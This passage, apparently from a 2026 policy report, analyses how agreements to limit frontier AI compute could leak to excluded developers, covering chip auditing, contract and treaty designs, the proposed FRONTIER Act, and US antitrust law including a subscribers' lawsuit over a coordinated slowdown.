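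The same incentive would not work against a non-signatory that rents chips to an excluded developer, because the provider breaks no law and pays no fine. An employee who revealed a customer's identity might also break a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers are more promising inside signatory companies, where they could report secret sales or the use of outside compute. Even if they rarely came forward, the chance of detection would discourage signatories from cheating.

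### The chip balance

An auditor can estimate how many chips are missing from all these records with a simple subtraction:

**chips produced − chips retired − chips located = unmonitored compute**

Suppose chip makers have produced 22 million chips and owners have retired 2 million, leaving 20 million in use. If inspectors and registries have located 19 million of these, the other million are unmonitored. Their owners may be doing nothing wrong, but the people verifying the agreement don't know who is using the chips.

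A small error in the estimated total can hide many chips. If the estimate of 20 million is 2% too low, an auditor who had located 20 million chips and believed that to be all of them would not know about another 400,000. Those would be enough for eight clusters of 50,000. If they were H200s, they could together deliver about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as the newest frontier training runs are thought to have used.

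The number of retired chips, though the smallest figure in the example, could easily cause the largest error. Chip makers know how many chips they have produced, but owners have little reason to report the chips they throw away, and a chip that one company retires can go to another. Suppose the counts of produced and located chips are each accurate to 1%, and the count of retired chips only to 20%. The errors are then 220,000, 190,000 and 400,000 chips. If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 490,000 chips.

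Real counts would be even harder. An auditor would have to count each chip model separately, since missing one B200 matters more than missing one H100. Uninstalled chips also complicate the count. They may have amounted to about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a buyer could divert some before anyone located them.

Even a perfect chip balance would not measure leakage, because reshuffling doesn't require anyone to hide a chip. The balance could show no unmonitored compute while the leakage rate was 100%. Counting chips is therefore most useful against smuggling and secret data centres. To detect leakage through open rental by a non-signatory, the auditor has to know who the customers are, and usually only the provider, the customer, a court or a government agency can supply that information.

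### Privacy and trade secrets

Better detection usually means someone sees more of a company's business. A cloud provider's records can show that a drug company has started a large project, and a developer's log contains its research plans and customers' conversations. Companies would have to trust the auditor not to reveal anything to their competitors.

Dean and Larsen's plan limits this exposure by making public only the shares of compute and descriptions of some projects, while the detailed log stays with the company and its auditor. The descriptions cover only projects that don't advance capabilities, so they should reveal little of commercial value. The log would also contain no transcripts for customers who pay for a service under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. This protects those customers but makes it harder for the auditor to tell whether they are doing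 AI research on the developer's behalf.

Hardware can also let two parties run a check without revealing their secrets to each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the owner cannot read. Before AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights went in, both sides used a cryptographic check called attestation to confirm what code would run there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, and it then gave Google a confidential report.

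An auditor might use the same technique to examine a compute log without taking it away. But AVERI tested one model on a set of questions, which is a far smaller job than checking all of a frontier developer's workloads. An enclave also cannot reveal compute that the developer never logged.

A neocloud that installs Fleet Intelligence for location checks sends data about its servers to Nvidia, its most important supplier. The program is open source and only reads data, so the neocloud can inspect what it collects and doesn't have to give Nvidia control of the machines. This reasonably answers fears of remote interference, but Nvidia would still learn more about its customers' operations.

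A War on the Rocks article doubts that technology can remove the conflict between assurance and secrecy. Better AI analysis helps an inspector detect violations, but also infer secrets from data that once seemed harmless. The article cites negotiations in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could tolerate, not on seismology. Signatories to a compute agreement would have to make the same kind of decision about an error of 2% or 6%.

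## How agreements can be designed to reduce leakage

Developers can limit the leakage from their own cap most easily by keeping their chips and changing what they use them for.

### Keeping chips in use

AI Futures Project proposes that at least 70% of compute go to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research. These floors would reduce leakage and leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the US government would impose them, but adds that voluntary pacing "might also be feasible".

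Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 66 of them to advance capabilities, as in Dean and Larsen's example. If it cut that use to 5 units by renting fewer chips, 61 units would return to the market. If outsiders account for half of all use, the elasticity of demand is 1 and the elasticity of supply is 0.5, outsiders would take about 30 of those units. Under the floors, the developer keeps the 61 units and uses them for other work, so nobody else can rent them.

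Some compute can still reach rivals indirectly. Suppose 50 of the 61 units go to serving customers, and 40% of this extra service replaces the use of other developers' models. Those developers would need 20 fewer units to serve their customers, but only those not bound by the same floors could move the spare chips into capabilities work. If these outsiders had provided a quarter of the replaced service, they would gain 5 units, a leakage rate of about 8%. These shares are invented, and the true rate may be lower while customers want more service than developers can supply. The outsiders would also lose the revenue that paid for the chips.

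The floors also have loopholes. A developer could sell model access to a partner that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. A non-signatory developer could also buy access to a signatory's coding agents and use them for its own research, while the signatory counts that work towards its 70% floor. An agreement would have to exclude such sales from the floor.

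The publication rule is meant to discourage developers from passing off capabilities research as safety work, since a developer that did so would pay for the compute and share the results with every competitor. But non-signatories can read the results too. AI Futures Project assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the developer's compute. It suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5% and raising it once the publication rules seem to work.

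A floor is also a percentage, so it doesn't limit growth in compute. If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year, 5% of it will exceed 66% of today's total in just under two years. AI Futures Project would adjust the floors as auditors measure how capable the models have become, but a voluntary agreement could do this only if its members accepted the new figures.

Because signatories keep their chips, they can return to research quickly if an outsider is about to overtake them. This makes signing less risky and may discourage outsiders from racing. For the same reason, capabilities could jump when the agreement ends, a danger AI Futures Project raises for long international agreements.

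### Contract terms for resellers and subtenants

Under a supply agreement, chips can reach an excluded developer through a permitted tenant or a second-hand buyer. A signatory cloud can try to control subletting with a clause in every rental contract. The clause would require the tenant to get consent before subletting, name the final user, and include the same clause in its contract with any subtenant.

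Companies sublet compute for ordinary reasons, so the clause could exempt subleases of fewer than, say, 1,000 chips. The cloud provider would then have to count related companies' subleases together. Otherwise, one company could use fifty shell companies, each subleasing slightly under 1,000 chips, to control almost all of a 50,000-chip cluster in a single building with fast connections between the chips.

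Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. If a customer secretly sublets its compute, the cloud provider can end the lease but may struggle to win much compensation, because it was paid in full. The contract could set the compensation in advance, although American courts won't enforce an amount far out of proportion to the likely loss.

Sellers of chips have even less control over later owners. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company that sells a patented product can't use its patents to restrict what later buyers do with it. A chip maker would have to require each owner to bind the next by contract, or keep a right to buy the chips back. It could also set conditions in its software licence. Nvidia licenses its drivers instead of selling them, and its licence for GeForce gaming cards has barred most data-centre use since 2017. A similar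 licence could deny updates to an unapproved owner, but the chips would still run on the old software.

Even perfect resale clauses would not prevent reshuffling, because a tenant that moves to a signatory cloud sublets nothing.

### Conditions from chip makers and foundries

Chip makers can put pressure on clouds that refuse to sign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists tools that chip makers could use, including checks on buyers, a chip registry, a chain of custody and location checks after sale. The paper combines these with hardware limits and legal controls in a global system for pausing AI training, but describes some of the hardware as not ready. A voluntary agreement could use the tracking tools now, and Nvidia is already introducing location checks for neoclouds based outside the United States.

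The condition has to cover old chips as well as new ones. Suppose that from the end of 2025 chip makers had barred buyers from using newly sold chips to serve excluded customers, and that the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year. Chips sold without the condition would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two, but they would still amount to 20 million H100e, 17 times what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A stricter condition would supply new chips only to clouds that closed their entire fleets to excluded customers, but it would do little to constrain a neocloud content to rent out the chips it already has. AMD, Google and Amazon would also have to impose the condition, or clouds could switch to their chips.

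TSMC could impose the same terms on Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom together. Demand for its most advanced chips is about three times its capacity, so it would lose little by turning one customer away. However, TSMC is several steps removed from the developers who use the chips, so it would depend on each chip designer to check its cloud customers and on each cloud provider to check its tenants.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose limits on chip production. If such a limit is fixed below what buyers want and combined with a cap on developers, chip makers will sell everything they are allowed to make, and others will take every chip that signatories give up. To avoid this, the production limit must fall along with signatories' purchases. If signatories order 100,000 fewer chips, chip makers must produce 100,000 fewer. Chip makers would lose those sales, and a joint decision to produce less would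 expose them to serious antitrust risk.

### Rewards and penalties

A neocloud will be more willing to sign if membership earns it about as much as the premium excluded buyers would pay. In the earlier CoreWeave example, a 10% premium on a fifth of its sales was worth $73 million a quarter. CoreWeave has about $47 billion of debt, so lowering its interest rate by 0.6 percentage points would save it about as much. A guarantee from Nvidia or a large developer might lower the rate by that amount, but the guarantor would have to pay if CoreWeave failed.

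Signatory developers could also promise to rent only from signatory clouds. The threat of losing customers might persuade a cloud to sign, but leaving a cloud that refuses could increase leakage. If Anthropic left Lambda because Lambda had not signed, Lambda would have many chips to rent out, and an excluded developer might want them.

Signatory developers could instead use reshuffling to reduce leakage by filling non-signatory clouds with their own work. In the market of 100 units, non-signatories hold 15 and the excluded buyer needs 5. If signatory developers move 12 units of work to the non-signatories under long leases, the tenants they displace can move to the signatory clouds. That leaves only 3 of the 5 units the excluded buyer needs, so the leakage rate cannot exceed 60%. However, this pays clouds for not signing, and they can use the income to build more capacity.

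For signatories that might cheat, a deposit is a better penalty than losing their place in the queue for chips, especially if the limit is short. Each signatory would pay a sum to an independent agent, who would return it at the end unless an arbitrator found a violation. If cheating brings an extra profit g in each period and the chance of detection is q, the deposit F deters it when:

**F ≥ g/q**

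If cheating earns a provider $73 million a quarter and has a 20% chance of detection, the deposit must be at least $365 million. At 7% interest, borrowing that amount would cost CoreWeave about $26 million a year. Leaving the decision to an arbitrator would also spare members from retaliating against one another. Levenstein and Suslow found that such retaliation made real cartels more likely to collapse. But a large deposit makes signing more expensive, and the providers most tempted to cheat may stay out and sell openly.

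### Coverage triggers and suspension clauses

The reshuffling result gives a test for when a supply agreement can work. The highest possible leakage rate is U/D, capped at 100%, where U is the capacity that non-signatories could make usable for excluded buyers and D is the capacity those buyers need. An agreement could therefore include a trigger, a clause that brings it into force only when U is less than D. To guarantee a leakage rate of at most 50%, members would wait until U was at most half of D.

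U is smaller than the total capacity outside the agreement. If only the five hyperscalers had signed at the end of 2025, 5.8 million H100e would have remained outside. Excluding the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies owned leaves 4.8 million. Suppose a third of that was in large enough clusters, and half of that third could change tenants before the limit ended. U would then be 0.8 million. Anthropic was using 1.19 million, so leakage could not exceed about 67%. Nobody has published reliable figures for either fraction, so an auditor would have to estimate them before the members could rely on the trigger.

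The trigger should specify an amount of compute rather than a market share. In the following example, the excluded buyer always needs 5 units while the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Time | World compute | Coverage must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 units | 95% |
| After one year | 250 units | 98% |
| After two years | 625 units | 99.2% |

An agreement that stayed at 96% coverage would work at the start and could leak completely a year later.

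A trigger also makes it easier for the first suppliers to sign. When reshuffling is easy, early signatories would normally lose sales without making anyone safer, but with a trigger they lose nothing until enough others have joined. However, suppliers whose signatures are needed to reach the threshold can then demand concessions. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004, the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, President Putin promised to speed up ratification, and Russia ratified later that year. Google, with a quarter of the world's AI compute, could bargain in the same way.

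A suspension clause would release signatories from their commitments if outside capacity grew so much after the agreement started that the limits no longer achieved anything. Suppliers may also be more willing to join if they know they can leave. But excluded developers could finance new non-signatory data centres to trigger the clause, which would give them access to the signatories' compute as well as the new compute.

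To make this harder, members could require two successive measurements above the threshold and use the time between them to recruit the new providers or ask chip makers to withhold supply. They could also restart the agreement only once U was well below D, so that small changes didn't keep turning it on and off. Measurement errors remain a problem. The error in the chip-balance example was about 490,000 chips, which could determine whether an agreement aimed at a developer of Anthropic's size should start.

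### Binding developers by law

A contract cannot bind a developer that refuses to sign it. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomes initiatives like the White House Accord but argues that it is enough for one company to abandon its voluntary commitments to endanger the public. He wants federal rules for all US frontier companies, with states free to set stricter ones.

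A law of this kind would apply to developers wherever they rent compute, so an American developer would gain nothing by moving from a signatory cloud to a non-signatory one, and clouds would not have to refuse anyone. Foreign developers would remain outside the law, so Amodei also wants to block chip shipments to China and Chinese access to data centres elsewhere. Congress may act on these restrictions first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal for the annual defence bill that would permanently ban both for the most advanced chips.

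*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's ideas have met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics think they don't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

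#### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, each with the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model it deploys and report critical safety incidents |
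| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, and have an annual audit |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months | Have a licensed outside organisation assess its safety measures continuously |

The bill sets no limit on compute and gives cloud companies and chip makers no duties. It would also leave much of what an excluded developer could do with leaked chips uncovered. Renting 50,000 H200s for 90 days would cost about $540 million and provide 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the developer spent little else on AI, it would exceed the compute threshold but stay below the $1 billion needed for the second tier. The developer would not need a safety framework or audit, and it would not have to publish a report if it kept the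 model for its own use.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow a new Under Secretary of Commerce to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and fall outside the law. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead let regulators quickly revise a compute threshold when developers reach the same performance with less compute.

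Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover developers that had not signed an agreement, and defying an order could cost them $10 million a day for each violation. But a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding of danger. These restrictions would make it hard to use the emergency power to maintain a lasting limit.

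Several objections concern enforcement. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that nobody could enforce the law if the Under Secretary did not want to, because the bill would permanently override state laws on the same subjects. He also objects that the bill does not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new office's many jobs, including licensing outside assessors, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

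Technology companies worry more about the cost of differing state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, so the estimate is of little use for judging what the FRONTIER Act's own requirements would cost.

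*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but Trahan was rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. She has published only an outline of her version, which would let stricter state laws stand and require audits of recursive self-improvement.

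Like the Remote Access Security Act, the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced if it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democratic control of both chambers should then help Trahan, but President Trump could veto the bill. In September, he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would drive the industry into bankruptcy, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

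### Controlling chips worldwide

A treaty could cover the foreign developers and data centres that American law cannot reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. SpaceX's 50,000 H200s could reach the upper limit in 14 hours.

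To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or two standard servers. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. A single cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do very little forbidden training, though someone might try to link many such clusters. Some other proposals that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention would start monitoring at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which would leave SpaceX's 50,000 H200s unmonitored.

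The low threshold would close most routes by which chips now reach excluded buyers, including reshuffling, because almost no usable capacity would remain outside the agreement. It would also extend government oversight to university laboratories, hospitals and small companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Finding every cluster would be difficult because 16 H100s draw only about 22 kilowatts and would not stand out in satellite images. The draft relies on mandatory reporting, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections to detect them, and on sanctions against countries that refuse to cooperate.

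Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that companies can manage it by slowing down, would have good reason to reject the treaty.

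The draft also estimates how long narrower agreements might last. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, compared with the year or so that AI Futures Project expects. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but a couple of years would still be far longer than the six-month limit a voluntary agreement might set.

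Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they describe how governments could build up to it in stages. AI Futures Project recommends acting early to prevent the spread of "dark compute", chips that are not monitored under any international agreement. A chip registry or location checks could begin before governments agree on any limit, and inspectors would not have to search later for chips that had been recorded at sale.

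## What competition law permits

Each supplier that joins a supply agreement leaves an excluded developer with fewer places to rent compute, but also makes the agreement look more like a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with somebody. American courts have been hostile to group boycotts for over a century. To be certain of leaving Anthropic short at the end of 2025, an agreement would have had to cover more than 94% of the world's compute. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), guidelines that US competition authorities withdrew in December 2024 presumed joint projects lawful if the participants held 20% of the market or less. An agreement within that limit would leave out at least four fifths of the world's compute.

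### How courts apply the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans all contracts, conspiracies and other combinations that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. The section also applies only to agreements between independent parties. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that a lawsuit cannot go ahead merely because competitors behaved alike.

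Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal because of their type, whatever good they do. The rule applies to competitors who fix prices, divide markets or limit output without any larger joint project. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the price was reasonable.

Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) divides into three steps. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

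The US Supreme Court has ruled against similar agreements even when the parties had good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers banned competitive bidding because they feared that low fees would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers in Washington stopped taking new cases from poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might well have improved the defendants' representation, but the Court found the boycott illegal per se.

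The Justice Department can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses and demand the whole amount from any one member of the group. If a developer proved that a boycott had cost it $1 billion in profit, a single neocloud that had signed could owe $3 billion. This risk makes signing less attractive, especially for small suppliers.

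### When refusing to sell becomes a group boycott

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) is probably the closest precedent for a supply agreement. The Guild's members, who made dresses, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild inspected shops, audited its members' books and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop. Compute suppliers would need much the same means of enforcement. The Supreme Court found the scheme illegal and held that the FTC did not have to hear evidence about the harm copying did. The Guild's members sold just over 60% of the country's more expensive dresses and other women's garments, a smaller share than the 71% of AI compute that the five hyperscalers own.

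In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for burners that an association they belonged to had not approved. The association tested burners for safety and durability, but one manufacturer complained that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Court let the manufacturer sue. A developer could make the same complaint if cloud providers cut it off for failing an industry safety test, particularly if competitors such as Google or SpaceX had helped to write the test.

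The Court has since narrowed the per se rule for boycotts. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) reserves it mainly for groups that have market power or control something their target needs in order to compete. A supply agreement is still exposed to the per se rule, because it can only work if its members control compute that the excluded developer needs. Members who controlled too little compute to block the developer would have a better legal defence, but the developer could rent elsewhere.

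Suppliers have more freedom to exchange facts than to agree on whom to serve. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to warn one another about builders who obtained extra cement by misusing their contracts. Cloud providers could similarly share evidence that a customer had lied about its owners, as long as each provider decided for itself whether to serve that customer.

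### Four ways to limit compute

| Arrangement | Likely legal treatment | Legal risk | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier refuses a buyer alone | Lawful, unless the supplier is protecting or building a monopoly | Low | High, because other suppliers can serve the buyer |
| Developers jointly limit output | May be illegal per se as an output restriction | High | Depends on whether they give up chips |
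| Suppliers jointly refuse a buyer | May be illegal per se as a group boycott | High, and higher as coverage grows | Low only if nearly all suppliers sign |
| Suppliers obey a government order | No violation if the order is valid | Very low | Low where the order applies |

A government order carries the least legal risk because suppliers do not have to agree on anything among themselves, and they cannot violate competition law by doing what another law requires. An order can also bind suppliers that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. Without an order, the safest choice is for each supplier to decide alone whether to limit supply, but this also lets developers get the most compute from suppliers that set no limits.

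Nvidia may be an exception, because so many clouds need its chips. *United States v. Colgate* (1919) allows a seller to announce its terms and refuse customers who do not follow them. Nvidia could therefore announce that it would not supply clouds that served developers above a certain limit. However, such a dominant company could face a monopolisation claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, and the Justice Department has reportedly already investigated Nvidia for monopolistic practices. If Nvidia put the condition in its contracts with clouds, courts would normally apply the rule of reason, because a supplier and its customer are not competitors. But if the clouds accepted only after Nvidia assured each of them that the others would too, a court could find an agreement among the clouds.

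Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which AI developers would pause work when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. He sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself, but considerable risk if they sign a contract to pause together. A shared outside auditor could make the agreement easier to defend. One developer's failed test would still stop its competitors' work, but the companies could argue that courts should apply the rule of reason because the tests were independent and objective.

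Government encouragement protects companies much less than a government order does. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their purchases. The Court replied that officials who "winked at them or tacitly approved them" could not give the companies immunity. President Trump's support for the White House Accord would not protect its signers if they added a supply clause. But they could safely lobby together for a law that imposed one, because *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) protects joint requests to government even when the companies hope to harm their competitors.

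Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to providing the antitrust protection required for a supply agreement. It lets the president organise voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying them out. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to withhold a product would be unusual, and cloud providers that did not join the agreement could still serve anyone.

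### What the research law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) protects some joint work by competitors. Courts must judge a contract for a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of the venture, they are liable only for actual losses, so the $3 billion claim would fall to $1 billion.

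The Act covers joint research, testing and the exchange of technical results. Cloud companies and developers could probably work together under it on better ways to audit compute logs, locate chips or distinguish training from inference. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide a product or service, and a cloud company's promise not to rent chips to someone is such a restriction. Felstead thinks development pauses may fall outside the Act too. He suggests that Congress add an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

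The Act also protects organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) gives some reason for caution about industry safety standards. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to vote at a fire-safety association's meeting, where they kept plastic pipes out of its code by 394 votes to 390.

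### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. The Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals the day he published them.

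Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July staff letter. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

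Public support for an idea is not necessarily an agreement to carry it out. However, the plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter naming all of them and asking each to impose the same restrictions. The Court inferred an agreement because the distributors knew that the plan required joint action and went along with it. But the distributors had changed their terms, while the AI executives had at that point mostly expressed support. Anthropic's later training delay somewhat strengthens the comparison, although the company says that it acted alone.

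The subscribers must also show that the slowdown harmed them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge also dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who alleged that Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only its cloud. A developer that cloud providers had refused to supply could prove harm much more easily, because it could show which chips it had lost and what it paid to replace them.

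SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the suit and arbitrate its dispute, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company leave the case. That ruling did not decide whether the four companies had made an illegal agreement.

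### The request for an exemption

Amodei's September essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start on safety work. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

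FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the creation of barriers to competitors (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). He also said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies asking for both, but stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Critics of the industry agreed with him. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

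Other officials were more open to cooperation, though not to an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because it is already legal. Most of the competition experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar position, favouring guidance over a new law.

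Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can answer that it has no present intention of suing, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable answer does not prevent it from suing later, and subscribers and excluded developers can sue regardless. Guidance is therefore most useful to companies that want to exchange technical information about threats, which carries little risk anyway. It would give little protection to cloud providers that jointly refused a customer worth tens of billions of dollars.

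### Whether preventing a disaster helps competition

According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and so favours competition. Suppose a joint delay reduces the industry's output by 5% of a year's total, but also reduces by two percentage points the chance of a disaster that would shut the industry down for five years. On average, the delay would prevent the loss of 10% of a year's output (0.02 × 5), twice the amount it gives up. If it reduced the chance by only half a point, it would prevent the loss of 2.5%, and total output would fall. The argument therefore depends on how much the delay reduces the chance of disaster, which experts dispute and a judge would struggle to estimate.

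Lawrence partly answers *Professional Engineers* by claiming a benefit that competition law already counts, whereas the engineers asked the Court to accept less competition in exchange for more safety. One expert who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks the case arguably prevents authorities from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. The expert also worries that if safety could justify a restriction, companies would soon offer many other social benefits as excuses.

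Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets competitors accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary for a larger legitimate project. If developers test their models together and delay a release until the tests are finished, the delay may be ancillary to the testing. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their own case by making the slowdown the main point. A supply agreement is harder to defend under this doctrine because its main purpose is refusing to sell.

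### The objection from smaller developers

Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*) that a privately coordinated slowdown "would lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects whoever has the best model at the time of a freeze to dominate the market. Former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya warns that smaller companies might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

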